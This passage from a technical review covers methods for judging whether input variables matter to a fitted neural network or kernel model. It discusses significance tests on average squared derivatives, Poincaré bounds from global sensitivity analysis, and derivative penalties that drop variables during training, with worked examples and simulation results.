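The estimates for the seven relevant variables are all within about 2% of the exact values. The errors come mostly from the network's slopes, which are slightly wrong, so evaluating them at more points wouldn't help. For X1, the choice of points contributes a standard error of only 0.004 with 100,000 points, and the estimate of 1.31 is about six standard errors too low.

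The estimate for X8 is 0.0000042, which is tiny but not zero, so the fitted network uses X8 even though X8 is irrelevant. Its typical slope is the square root of the estimate, or about 0.002. If the slope were steady, moving X8 across its whole range would change the output by 0.004, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. An auditor should conclude that the network does not ignore X8, but a scientist should still conclude that X8 is irrelevant, because training on finite, noisy data leaves small slopes like this one even for irrelevant variables.

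Separating X8 from the other variables here doesn't require a formal test, because the estimate for X7, the weakest relevant variable, is 2,400 times the estimate for X8. But this problem is unusually easy, with noise accounting for only about 0.03% of the variance of Y and 12,500 examples per input variable. With less data or more noise, the estimates for weak variables overlap with those for irrelevant ones.

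### Horel and Giesecke's significance test

The null hypothesis is that λ_j = 0 for the true regression function, which gives the average outcome for each combination of inputs. The test is therefore about the relevance of input j to the outcome, and the network is only an estimate of the true function. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if λ̂_j is larger than it would be in 95% of data sets where the hypothesis is true.

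Under the null hypothesis, the true slope with respect to x_j is zero, so any such slope in the fitted network is an error. λ̂_j is then the average squared slope of the network's error. Horel and Giesecke argue that the error, multiplied by a factor r that grows with the sample size, approaches a random function h* with a known distribution. Therefore r²·λ̂_j approaches the average squared slope of h*. With d inputs and n examples, r² is (n/log n) raised to the power (d + 1)/(2d + 1). For eight inputs, r² is about 122 with 100,000 examples and 374 with a million, so ten times as much data shrinks the λ̂ of an irrelevant variable to about a third.

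They give two ways to compute the limiting distribution:

- The series method writes h* as a sum of sines and cosines with random coefficients. The average squared slope becomes a ratio of two weighted sums of squared normal variables, multiplied by B², where B is an upper limit on the size of the true function and its derivatives. In the simulation they kept the low-frequency terms and drew 10,000 samples.
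- The discretization method generates 500 networks with random weights. It draws a random score for each, with a larger spread for networks with larger outputs, and computes the average squared slope of the network with the highest score. They repeated the draw 10,000 times.

The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, because the proof needs to limit the networks' complexity and the known bounds for deeper networks are too loose. The inputs must fill a box, with positive density everywhere in it, and the hidden layer must grow with the sample size at a controlled rate. The fitted network must also come close to the best function in a much larger class.

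The theory calls for caution for two reasons. First, the noise level cancels out of the series formula, although noisier data should give irrelevant variables larger slopes. Second, Horel and Giesecke prove that the fit converges in mean squared error and then draw conclusions about its slopes, but a function can converge to zero while its slopes do not, as sin(nx)/n does when n grows. They bound the derivatives of the functions they consider, but the bound no longer holds once the error is multiplied by the growing factor r, so the conclusions about slopes need a further argument.

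Much of the evidence for the test therefore comes from simulations. Horel and Giesecke generated 250 data sets from the function above, and both versions of the test detected all seven relevant variables in every data set. A t-test in a linear regression always detected X7 but detected each of the other six in only 5% to 10% of the data sets, because a straight line can't capture their effects.

At the 5% level, the series method wrongly declared X8 significant in 35% of the data sets. Horel and Giesecke suspect that the limiting distribution underestimates how much λ̂ varies in finite samples. A well-calibrated 5% test should reject a true null hypothesis in about 12 of 250 data sets, but the discretization method never rejected it for X8, which means that its threshold is too high. Horel and Giesecke describe the method's performance as perfect, but the high threshold did no harm here only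 because the relevant variables are so easy to detect. The threshold also depends on how the analyst draws the random weights, since steeper random networks produce a higher one.

A repeat of the simulation with correlated inputs and the discretization method gave a false-positive rate of 0.004, or one data set in 250. The correlations were 0.1 between X1 and X2, 0.3 between X4 and X7, and 0.5 between X5 and X6. X8 did not correlate with any other variable, so the result provides little evidence about the harder case of an irrelevant variable that correlates with relevant ones.

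### House prices

Horel and Giesecke also applied the discretization version to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. They predicted the logarithm of the sale price from 68 standardized variables, using a network with 150 hidden units. Under the test, 64 variables were significant. The previous sale price had the largest λ̂, at 1.640, followed by the area of the land at 1.615 and the month of sale at 1.340. The area of the house ranked tenth, at 0.057. The four variables that were not significant, all measures of price changes, had λ̂ values between 0.00001 and 0.00005.

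The figure for the month of sale is suspiciously large. Horel and Giesecke attribute it to seasonality, since spring usually brings the most listings and the best prices. But a λ̂ of 1.34 implies a typical slope of about 1.16 per standard deviation of the month, and one standard deviation is roughly three and a half months. If that slope were steady, prices would more than triple over that time. (If Horel and Giesecke also standardized the logarithm of the price, it would change by more than one standard deviation.) Seasonal effects are far smaller. The figure may be this large because the network's predictions change sharply between whole months, where no data constrain them. Comparing the predictions for neighbouring months would directly show the size of the seasonal effect.

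The data also violate the theory's assumptions. Months and bedrooms take only whole values, so they have no density. The total assessed value is the sum of two other inputs, the assessed value of the land and that of the buildings and improvements, so the data cannot fill a box.

### Calibrating with noise variables

A simple way to find out how large λ̂ gets for irrelevant variables is to append k columns of random numbers to the data, train one network on all the columns, and compare each real variable's λ̂ with those of the noise columns. If x_j is irrelevant, independent of the other inputs, and distributed like the noise, it is equivalent to another noise column, so its λ̂ is the largest of the k + 1 values with probability 1/(k + 1). With 19 noise columns, counting x_j as relevant only if its λ̂ is larger than all of theirs gives a 5% test, which requires no theory about limiting distributions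 and no retraining.

Horel and Giesecke use noise columns for a narrower purpose, to compensate for not knowing the constant B that their series method requires. If B is too small, the test rejects too often, and if it is too large, the test loses power. They compute the limiting distribution with B = 1 and rescale it to match the largest λ̂ among several noise columns. This also makes the threshold depend on the noise level again, because noisier data produce larger slopes on the noise columns. However, the rescaling did not prevent the 35% false-positive rate.

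### Permutation tests

Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, avoid limiting distributions by shuffling the data. They train a network and compute λ̂_j. Then they shuffle the values in column j to break any link between x_j and the outcome, train a new network on the shuffled data, and compute λ̂_j again. They do this for 500 shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets with a larger λ̂_j than the original.

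The method works for any network whose derivatives we can compute, including deep ones, but it requires a lot of computation. Testing all 68 variables in the house-price data would take 34,000 rounds of training. In the paper's simulations with independent inputs and 500 observations, the false-positive rates for networks with one and two hidden layers were between 2.4% and 5.6%.

Correlated inputs are a more serious problem. Mandel and Barnett simulated eight inputs, one of them irrelevant, with correlations taken from real data on concussion patients. The false-positive rate was 5% with independent inputs, 9% when the average size of the correlations was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60.

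Shuffling column j destroys its link with the other inputs as well as with the outcome. In the original data, a network can partly use x_j in place of a correlated variable and lose little accuracy, so the slope for x_j varies a lot from one data set to the next. In the shuffled data, the network can't do this, so the slopes stay closer to zero and the comparison values are too small.

In a linear regression, if the other inputs predict 75% of the variance of x_j, the variance of its estimated coefficient is four times as large as it would be without the correlation. Shuffling x_j removes that correlation, so a threshold that gives a 5% false-positive rate in the shuffled data would give about 33% in the original data. Drawing the replacement values from the distribution of x_j conditional on the other inputs would solve the problem, but the analyst would have to know that distribution. Using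 noise columns to set the threshold fails for the same reason as shuffling, since they don't correlate with the other inputs.

Mandel and Barnett recommend the test when the inputs are close to independent. They applied it to genetic data on 2,890 people, 1,760 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The test linked the disease to two of the three genes that earlier studies had implicated, and to neither of the two comparison genes. A linear model and an additive model of smooth curves led to the same conclusions for all five genes, so the network added little in this case.

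### A Bayesian test

In *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) train a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. They draw many sets of weights from this distribution and compute the slope at a data point for each set, which gives a distribution of plausible slopes at that point.

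The evidence for a zero slope is the share of this distribution where the density is no higher than at zero. The evidence is 1 if the density peaks at zero, and close to 0 if zero is far in the tail. For a normal distribution centred two standard deviations from zero, it is about 0.05, the same as an ordinary two-sided p-value.

This approach needs the signed slope at individual points. The average squared derivative is positive for practically every draw, so zero would always be at the edge of its distribution, even for an irrelevant variable. To judge a variable as a whole, Liu and colleagues compute the evidence at every data point and take the median.

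They tested the method on Horel and Giesecke's function but raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 1, which makes the variance of the noise almost three times that of the function. The evidence for a zero slope was highest for the irrelevant variable, as it should be, at 0.637. It was 0.278 for X7, the weak linear variable, and at most 0.029 for X1 through X6. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the method would miss X7, which a t-test in a linear regression on the same data detected with a p-value below 0.001. A cutoff between 0.278 and 0.637 would classify all eight variables correctly, but choosing it would require already knowing which variables are relevant.

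In another simulation, 50 of 100 inputs were irrelevant. With 10,000 examples, the method classified every input correctly. With 1,000 examples, it found 84% of the relevant inputs, and 18% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant. The t-test found 54% of the relevant inputs, but 10% of its selections were irrelevant.

### Methods that do not test λ

Another option is to build the network so that a simpler quantity can be tested. Tan and colleagues multiply the inputs by a learned matrix before passing them to the rest of the network. Each column corresponds to one variable, which can't affect the output if its column is zero. Penalties during training push unneeded columns to zero, and a chi-square test then checks whether each remaining column differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The test still needs accurate derivatives of the rest of the network, so their theory restricts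 the activation function.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, select relevant variables without training a network at all. They rely on Stein's formula, which recovers average derivatives of an unknown function from the data alone if we know the distribution of the inputs. For a single standard normal input x, the second-order version is

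E[y·(x² − 1)] = E[f″(x)]

If y = x², for example, the left side is E[x⁴] − E[x²] = 3 − 1 = 2, which is the second derivative of x². With many inputs, the formula gives a matrix of average second derivatives. If a variable is irrelevant, its row and column are zero. Du and colleagues estimate this matrix from the data, compute its leading eigenvectors, and keep the variables with large entries in those eigenvectors.

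The method provably selects exactly the relevant variables with high probability if the number of examples grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs, p. An initial screening step reduces this requirement to s·log p, where s is the number of relevant inputs. The method has no network to tune and no training that could get stuck in a poor solution.

The guarantee depends on the distribution of the inputs. The main case is normally distributed inputs, where the analyst only has to estimate the covariance matrix. Other distributions can work if the analyst knows or can estimate how the density changes from point to point. The formula fails for the uniform inputs in Horel and Giesecke's example, because the density is flat inside the box and drops abruptly to zero at the edges.

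Second derivatives also miss some variables that first derivatives catch. If y = x, the left side of the formula is E[x³] − E[x] = 0, so the formula doesn't detect a purely linear effect. Du and colleagues acknowledge this for the screening step and suggest using a linear screening method in such cases. The formula also misses sin(x), because its curvature is positive on one side of zero and negative on the other, and so averages to zero. The theorem excludes both cases by requiring that the matrix of average second derivatives have no zero eigenvalues in the directions that matter. An analyst who doesn't know the function can't check this condition in advance.

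## How much can a variable with a small average squared derivative change the output?

Horel and Giesecke's fitted network depends slightly on the irrelevant variable X8, with an estimated λ of 0.0000042, but a significance test doesn't measure how much X8 can change the output. Engineers have the same problem with simulation models that have dozens of uncertain inputs, such as the friction of a riverbed in a flood model. They use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output, and they call λ_j a derivative-based global sensitivity measure.

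Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009) proved that λ_j limits how much output variance x_j can cause if the inputs are independent and x_j has a uniform or normal distribution. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2013), Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues extended the result to a large class of other distributions.

### The total effect

To find the total effect of x_j, fix all the other inputs at randomly chosen values, let x_j vary, and compute the variance of the output. Then average this variance over many choices of the other inputs:

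T_j = E[Var(f(X) | all inputs except X_j)]

For the term 0.1·X7, with X7 uniform between −1 and 1, the total effect is 0.01 times the variance of X7, or 0.0033. For X2·X3, the variance with X3 fixed is X3²/3, which averages 1/9, so the total effect of X2 is 0.111. X3 has the same total effect, because each variable's total effect includes their whole interaction. The total effects can therefore add up to more than the variance of the output. Dividing T_j by the output variance gives the total Sobol' index, the share of the variance that involves x_j.

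T_j is also half the average squared change in the output when we redraw x_j at random and keep the other inputs the same. The typical change is therefore √(2·T_j), or about 0.08 for X7.

If the inputs are independent, T_j is also the increase in the lowest achievable mean squared error when a model cannot use x_j. Horel and Giesecke refitted their network without each variable in turn. The error rose by 0.089 without X1, 0.112 without X2 and 0.0035 without X7, close to the exact total effects of 0.089, 0.111 and 0.0033.

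### The Poincaré bound

For independent inputs,

T_j ≤ C_j·λ_j

where C_j is the Poincaré constant of the distribution of x_j. This is the smallest number for which

Var(g(X_j)) ≤ C_j·E[g′(X_j)²]

for every function g of x_j alone whose changes we can recover by integrating its slope. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Fix every input except x_j. The output is now a function g of x_j alone, and its slope g′ is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_j.
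2. Apply the one-variable inequality to g. Since the inputs are independent, x_j has the same distribution whatever the values of the others, so the same C_j always works.
3. Average both sides over the other inputs. The left side becomes T_j and the right side becomes C_j·λ_j.

For a uniform distribution on an interval of length L, C is (L/π)². If we measure x from the left end of the interval, we can write g as a constant plus a sum of waves a_n·cos(nπx/L), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each wave adds a_n²/2 to the variance of g and (nπ/L)²·a_n²/2 to its average squared slope. Because n is at least 1, the variance is at most (L/π)² times the average squared slope. The two are equal if g contains only the first wave, which either always increases or always decreases across the interval.

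For a normal distribution, C equals the variance. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, derive the constants for several other distributions and give a numerical method for the rest. On the interval from −1 to 1, C is 0.173 for a triangular distribution and 0.405 for a uniform one. C is never less than the variance of x_j, because the function g(x) = x has slope 1 and the same variance as x_j.

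If the estimate for X8 is correct, its total effect on the network's output is at most 0.405 × 0.0000042, or 0.0000017. Redrawing X8 therefore typically changes the output by at most 0.0018, less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise. Unlike the earlier estimate of X8's effect, this bound doesn't assume the slope is steady.

But the bound limits only the average effect. Suppose f = x1·s(x2), where s is 100 for one value of x2 in a million and 0 otherwise, and x1 is uniform between −1 and 1. Then λ_1 is 0.01, the same as for X7, but when s is 100, x1 can change the output by 200. An auditor who worries about rare failures needs to look at the largest derivatives as well as the average squared derivative.

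### Why the rankings disagree

All eight inputs in the simulation are uniform between −1 and 1, so C is 4/π², or about 0.405, for each of them.

| Variable | Where it appears | λ | Bound, C·λ | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | X1² | 1.333 | 0.540 | 0.089 |
| X2, X3 | X2·X3 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| X4 | cos(X4) | 0.273 | 0.111 | 0.019 |
| X5, X6 | exp(X5·X6) | 0.487 | 0.197 | 0.130 |
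| X7 | 0.1·X7 | 0.01 | 0.0041 | 0.0033 |
| X8 | nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is close to the total effect for X2 and X7, whose effects are linear when the other inputs are fixed. For a linear effect, the ratio of the bound to the total effect is C divided by the variance of the input, which is 1.22 for a uniform distribution and exactly 1 for a normal one.

For X1, the bound is six times too large and exceeds the variance of the whole function, 0.356, so it gives no useful limit. The function x² falls from 1 to 0 and rises to 1 again. It is steep near both ends, but the two changes cancel, so the output never gets far from its average. λ includes the steepness on both sides. X1 therefore ranks first by λ, even though X5, X6, X2 and X3 all have larger total effects.

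An analyst who knows that an effect is symmetric about the middle of the interval can drop the waves with odd n, which divides C by four and lowers the bound for X1 to 0.135.

Differences in units can distort the ranking much more. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss studied a simulation of water levels on the Vienne river in France during floods. Its 37 independent inputs were 24 friction coefficients, 12 changes to the slope of the riverbed, and the flow rate. The simulation software computed all 37 derivatives by automatic differentiation. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss averaged the squared derivatives over 20,000 random input points, though they note that industrial studies typically use 100 to 1,000. For 32 of the inputs, the bound was close to zero. The table shows the other five, with the last two columns given as shares of the output's variance.

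| Input | λ | C | Bound | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel friction, section 11 | 0.0057 | 40.5 | 0.625 | 0.456 |
| Channel friction, section 12 | 0.00027 | 40.5 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Slope change, section 11 | 0.109 | 0.976 | 0.288 | 0.293 |
| Slope change, section 12 | 0.0066 | 0.976 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Rate of flow | 0.000036 | 2,441 | 0.235 | 0.239 |

The rate of flow has the smallest λ of the five inputs, although it accounts for about 24% of the variance. Its λ is small because its values are spread over hundreds of units. C grows with the square of the spread, so multiplying λ by C corrects for this. The resulting bounds rank the three important inputs correctly. Two bounds are slightly below the total effects because both columns are estimates from random samples.

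An accurate value of C can also change which inputs an engineer decides to ignore. For the slope change at section 12, an older, cruder constant gave a bound of 0.116, too high to ignore under a typical cutoff of 0.05. The exact constant gives a bound of 0.017, which is below that cutoff.

### Screening

The bound is most useful for finding variables that an analyst can safely ignore. Lamboni and colleagues tested it on a function of 20 inputs, ten of which had almost no effect. The bound for each of those ten was at most 1.4% of the output's variance. But for one influential input with an exponential distribution, the bound was eight times the output's variance, although the input's total effect was only 16.5% of that variance. Lamboni and colleagues suspect that the distribution's long tail produced a few extremely large slopes.

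They used 4.4 million runs of the function to estimate the Sobol' indices and 210,000 to estimate the derivatives, though they did not try to minimize the computation for either. For a neural network with independent inputs, we can also estimate a total effect directly by redrawing x_j and comparing the outputs. This takes an extra forward pass per variable at each point, whereas one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the variables. The bound therefore saves the most computation when there are thousands of inputs, and the analyst can then compute total effects for the few variables it doesn't rule out.

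### A large derivative with almost no effect

There is no similar bound in the other direction. The function 0.01·sin(1000x), with x uniform between −1 and 1, stays within 0.01 of zero, and its variance is about 0.00005. But its slope is 10·cos(1000x), so λ is about 50. That is 5,000 times the λ of 0.1·X7, even though X7 has about 67 times the total effect.

In the sum of waves, each wave's contribution to λ is its contribution to the variance multiplied by the square of its frequency, which is a million here. Since the frequency can be as high as we like, λ can be large even when the effect is arbitrarily small.

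### Gaps in the data

If C_j is finite and λ_j is zero, T_j must also be zero. In the earlier example with data on two separate intervals, λ was zero but the total effect was not, so no finite C exists.

C also grows without limit as a gap opens in the data. Suppose that a share ε of the data is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the rest evenly over the two intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The earlier function, which rises from −1 to 1 across the middle and is flat on either side, then has a λ of ε and a variance of 1 − 2ε/3. C must be at least the variance divided by λ, which is about 99 if ε is 1% and about 10,000 if ε is 0.01%. If the data were spread evenly from −2 to 2, C would be only 1.6.

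Muckenhoupt's criterion, which Roustant, Barthe and Iooss explain, also gives an upper limit on C. Each point x has a product, which is the probability of a value farther from the median than x on the same side, times the integral of 1/density between the median and x. If A is the largest of these products, C is between A/2 and 4A. When ε is 1%, A is 99, so C is at most 396.

A λ of 0.01 therefore suggests that the variable has little effect if the data cover the range evenly, but not if only 1% of them lie in the middle. In a simulation study, the engineer chooses the input distributions and can compute C exactly. With observed data, the analyst has to estimate the density, and C depends most on the regions with the fewest observations.

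### Weighted bounds

In *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024), the bound gives different weights to slopes at different values of x_j:

T_j ≤ C·E[w(X_j)·(∂f/∂x_j)²]

For a uniform input between −1 and 1, the standard choice is w(x) = (1 − x²)/2, with C = 1. This gives less weight to slopes near the ends, where a change in the output affects only the few points between it and the end. The weighted bound is exact for linear effects, so it equals the total effect for X2 and X7. The bound falls from 0.197 to 0.141 for X5, and from 0.540 to 0.267 for X1, where it is still three times the total effect.

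The weight can also be chosen to make the bound exact for any suitable function that only increases or only decreases. Heredia and colleagues estimate the average effect of x_j on the output and construct the weight from it. They tested the method with 150 sample points on a flood model with eight inputs. The bounds were close to the total effects, except for the effect of the dyke's height on the cost of flooding and maintenance. This effect changes direction, so the method's guarantee does not cover it.

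Weights also extend the bound to some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto distribution, for which the unweighted inequality has no finite C.

### Lower bounds

The waves also give lower bounds. If we expand f in products of waves in the different inputs, T_j is the sum of the variances of all the terms that involve x_j. Variances are never negative, so the sum of any subset of them is a lower bound on T_j. We can compute each variance from derivatives by multiplying the partial derivative by the slope of the wave before averaging. This uses the sign and location of the partial derivative, which are lost in λ_j.

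For X7, the first wave alone gives a lower bound of 0.00329, so the total effect is between 0.00329 and 0.00405. For X1, the first wave contributes nothing because x² is symmetric, but the second wave gives a lower bound of 0.082, close to the true value of 0.089.

*Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (2019) introduced these bounds, replacing the cosines with other functions when the inputs are not uniform. In *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2023), Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues use regression to select a few terms, which makes the method practical with many inputs. In *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025), Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues add weights and fit the expansion to the function's values and derivatives together.

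Coefficients estimated from a finite sample contain errors, so a computed lower bound can exceed the true total effect. But in the flood model, Heredia and colleagues got accurate estimates from a few terms, even for the dyke's height, for which the upper bounds were poor.

### Correlated inputs

Step 2 of the proof fails if the inputs are correlated, because the distribution of x_j then depends on the values of the other inputs. In the earlier example of a U-shaped domain, x1 takes every value from 0 to 3, so its own distribution has a finite C. But near the top of the U, fixing x2 leaves x1 either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. If the data are spread evenly over the U, λ_1 is zero and T_1 is 0.02, so the bound is false.

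Squared derivatives also omit information that matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose x1 and x2 are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. For both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, λ is 1 for each variable, but the sum has a variance of 3.8 and the difference has a variance of 0.2. To distinguish the two functions, we need the average product of the two partial derivatives, which is 1 for the sum and −1 for the difference.

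Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, handles this by grouping correlated inputs into blocks that are independent of one another. The bound limits the total effect of a block, using the partial derivatives with respect to all its variables. If the bound is small, an analyst can ignore every variable in the block, but if it is large, it doesn't show which of them matter. The constants are also harder to find than for single variables. Heredia derives them for several families of distributions, including some in which the analyst specifies the distribution of each variable separately from the dependence between them. In a flood model with dependent inputs, the weighted bounds were more accurate than earlier unweighted ones.

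## How can a penalty on derivatives make training drop a variable?

Ordinary training leaves small slopes on irrelevant variables, as it did on X8 in Horel and Giesecke's simulation. A derivative penalty reduces these slopes by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the partial derivatives. Some penalties only make the slopes smaller, but others make them exactly zero for some variables, so training selects variables while it fits the function.

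The best-known penalty of the second kind comes from Rosasco and colleagues, whose method chooses the function f that minimizes

(1/n)·Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + τ·(2·Σ_j √λ̂_j + ν·‖f‖²)

The first term is the mean squared error on the n training examples. The second sums the square roots of the data-point estimates, one per variable, so each variable contributes the root-mean-square slope of f in that variable. The last term, ‖f‖², is small for smooth functions and large for wiggly ones. The number τ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and ν sets the weight of the smoothness term within it.

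### Why the square root matters

Suppose a linear model has one standardized input and slope w, and the best-fitting slope is b = 0.3. The mean squared error is then (w − 0.3)² plus a constant. The data-point estimate is w², and its square root is |w|. This example omits the smoothness term and gives the penalty a weight of 1.

- With the square root, the loss is (w − 0.3)² + |w|. For positive w its slope is 2w + 0.4, which is always above zero, and for negative w its slope is always below zero. The minimum is therefore at exactly w = 0.
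- Without the square root, the loss is (w − 0.3)² + w². Its slope is 4w − 0.6, so the minimum is at w = 0.15.

Near w = 0, a small increase in w reduces the error at a rate of 0.6. The penalty |w| rises at a rate of 1 however small w is, so the increase raises the total of error and penalty. The penalty w² is almost flat near zero, so a small enough increase in w always lowers the total. Even if we multiply w² by 100, the best w is 0.3/101, or about 0.003.

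The square root also shrinks the slopes of variables that it keeps. If b were 0.8, the minimum would be at w = 0.3. Rosasco and colleagues therefore use the penalty only to choose the variables, then fit a new function of those variables without the penalty.

### Four penalties on the same derivatives

With many variables and data points, the partial derivatives form a table, with a row for each variable and a column for each point. Rosasco and colleagues compare their penalty with three others that combine the same entries differently. To see the differences, suppose there are four variables and four data points, and consider four possible tables:

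- Scattered: each variable has slope 1 at one point, a different point for each variable, and 0 elsewhere.
- One variable: a single variable has slope 1 at all four points, and the others have slope 0.
- One point: all four variables have slope 1 at the same point and 0 elsewhere.
- Spread out: every slope is ¼.

The first three penalties below are averages over the data points.

| Table of slopes | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Length of the gradient | Sum of root-mean-squares per variable |
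|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One variable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Spread out | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sum of squares is lowest when the slopes are spread out. Penalizing it makes the function smoother but doesn't push training to drop any variable. Penalizing the sum of absolute values can set individual entries to zero, but this sum is the same for the first three tables, so it doesn't depend on whether the zeros fall in the same row. A function can have many zero slopes and still use every variable somewhere.

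Penalising the length of the gradient groups the partial derivatives by point. This favours functions that are completely flat at most points and change sharply at a few, like an image with large areas of one colour and sharp edges.

Only the last penalty, the one with the square root of λ̂_j, groups the entries by variable. It is twice as large when the function uses four variables at one point each as when it uses one variable at all four points. It is the same for the one-variable table and the spread-out one, just as |w1| + |w2| is the same for slopes of 1 and 0 as for ½ and ½. Which of these two tables training favors depends on the fit, and a variable drops out when giving it a small slope would improve the fit by less than it would increase the penalty, as in the example with b = 0.3.

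### How the algorithm works

Rosasco and colleagues use kernel methods because in a kernel space both the value and the slope of a function at a point are inner products. In the simplest case, the linear function f(x) = w·x, the value at x is the dot product of w with x, and the slope in the second variable is the dot product of w with (0, 1, 0, …, 0). For a general smooth kernel k, the value at x is the inner product of f with the kernel centred at x, and the slope is the inner product of f with the kernel's partial derivative there. A computer can therefore calculate the slopes exactly from a formula, without making small changes to the inputs.

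This also turns a search over infinitely many functions into a search over a finite list of numbers. The loss depends only on f's values and slopes at the training points and on ‖f‖². Any part of f that is perpendicular to the kernels and kernel derivatives at those points increases ‖f‖² without changing those values or slopes, so the best function has no such part. It is a weighted sum of n kernels and n·d kernel derivatives, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of variables. With 100 examples and 20 variables, there are 2,100 weights.

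The mean squared error and the smoothness term have well-defined gradients, but the derivative penalty has a kink wherever a whole row of slopes is zero. The algorithm that Rosasco and colleagues propose deals with the two parts in turn:

1. Start from the zero function.
2. Extrapolate from the last two solutions, which speeds up convergence.
3. Take a gradient step that reduces the error and the smoothness term, ignoring the derivative penalty.
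4. Take a shrinking step, which replaces the result with a nearby function that has a lower derivative penalty.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the function hardly changes.

If the algorithm could change each slope separately, the shrinking step would only have to multiply each variable's row of slopes by 1 − t/r, where r is the root-mean-square of the row and t is a threshold, and set the row to zero if r is below t. With t = 0.1, a row with r = 0.5 would keep 80% of its size, and a row with r = 0.08 would become zero at every point. But all the slopes belong to one function, so reducing one changes the others. Step 4 therefore needs its own loop, which gives an approximate answer. If these answers become accurate quickly enough from one round of the whole algorithm to the next, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/k² after k rounds.

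Because of this approximation, the computed slopes of a dropped variable are small but usually not exactly zero. The algorithm therefore uses the inner loop to decide which variables to drop. This loop keeps a vector for each variable and limits its length. If the length stays below the limit, the exact solution has zero slope in that variable at every training point. In the example with b = 0.3, this corresponds to comparing the error's pull of 0.6 with the penalty's limit of 1.

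### What the guarantee covers

Let R be the set of relevant variables and R̂ the set that the method selects. Rosasco and colleagues prove that the probability that R̂ contains all of R tends to 1 as the number of examples grows. The method therefore doesn't miss relevant variables in the limit, but it may also select irrelevant ones. (The summary at the start of their paper prints the inclusion the other way round, with R̂ inside R. The theorem, its proof and their discussion all support the version given here.)

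The proof shows that the fitted function approaches the best function in the kernel space closely enough that its slopes converge too. If a variable is relevant, its true λ is above zero, so with enough data the estimate is also above zero. If a variable is irrelevant, the estimate tends to zero but may be positive for every finite sample, in which case the method still selects the variable. A method that always selected every variable would also satisfy the theorem. Rosasco and colleagues leave proving that the method excludes irrelevant variables to future work.

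For the theorem to hold, the outputs must be bounded, the kernel must be smooth enough, and τ must tend to zero as the data grow, but more slowly than n^(−1/4). A fixed τ could keep removing a relevant variable with a weak effect, however much data there was. A variable counts as relevant if the best function in the kernel space depends on it, so the choice of kernel matters. In one of the paper's simulations, the output was x1·x2 plus noise, with 18 irrelevant inputs. With a linear kernel, which can't represent a product, the method selected variables no better than chance even as the sample grew.

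### Experiments

The clearest demonstration uses the function

f = (1/π)·(x1² + x2²)·exp(−(x1² + x2²))

which is shaped like a crater. It is zero at the centre, rises to about 0.117 on a circle of radius 1, and falls again outside it. Rosasco and colleagues hid these two variables among 20, all uniform between −2 and 2, and trained on 100 noisy examples. They used another 100 examples to choose τ. Their method was the only one of those they compared that recovered the shape of the function. The others included models that add up separate functions of single variables, and no such sum has the shape of a crater. The comparison favours their method somewhat, since it used a Gaussian kernel while several competitors used polynomial ones.

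Specialized methods did better on simpler functions. An additive method worked better when the output was a sum of four squares, and a sparse linear model on products of the inputs worked better when the output was a sum of such products.

That kind of sparse model has its own weakness. Rosasco and colleagues tested one on a problem with ten inputs, three of them relevant, and only 30 training examples. Ten variables give 66 possible terms of degree two or less. As more of the terms in the three relevant variables entered the true function, the sparse linear model got worse because it had to find each term separately. The derivative penalty performed about equally well throughout because it penalizes dependence on variables, not individual terms, and the number of relevant variables stayed at three.

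Another set of simulations varied the total number of variables from 10 to 40 and the number of relevant ones from two to six. The number of examples needed to reach a 10% selection error depended more on the number of relevant variables than on the total number.

On seven real data sets, the method usually predicted about as well as ordinary kernel regression on all the variables, but used fewer of them. On stock data it kept almost all the variables. Its advantage was therefore mostly a shorter list of variables, and nobody knows the correct list for these data.

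### Exact shrinking, groups and correlated inputs

Gregorová and colleagues minimize the same kind of loss with a different algorithm, which keeps a separate copy of the table of slopes and gradually forces it to match the function's slopes. Because the entries of the copy can change independently, the simple shrinking rule applies and sets whole rows to exactly zero.

They tested it on 18 inputs, six of them relevant. To score a selection, they took all the variables that were either relevant or selected and computed the share that were not both. A perfect selection scores 0, and keeping all 18 variables scores 0.67. In their first experiment, with 110 training examples, the new algorithm scored 0.32 and that of Rosasco and colleagues scored 0.73, which is worse than keeping every variable. The guarantee does not cover samples of this size.

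Gregorová and colleagues attribute their better predictions to the exact shrinking step. But the loss has a single minimum, so two algorithms run to convergence with the same settings must reach the same function. The difference in predictions must come from incomplete convergence or from the settings, and they ran the older code with its defaults. When they made pairs of relevant inputs strongly correlated, the older algorithm selected variables slightly better at 110 examples (0.26 against 0.29, where lower is better) but still predicted less accurately.

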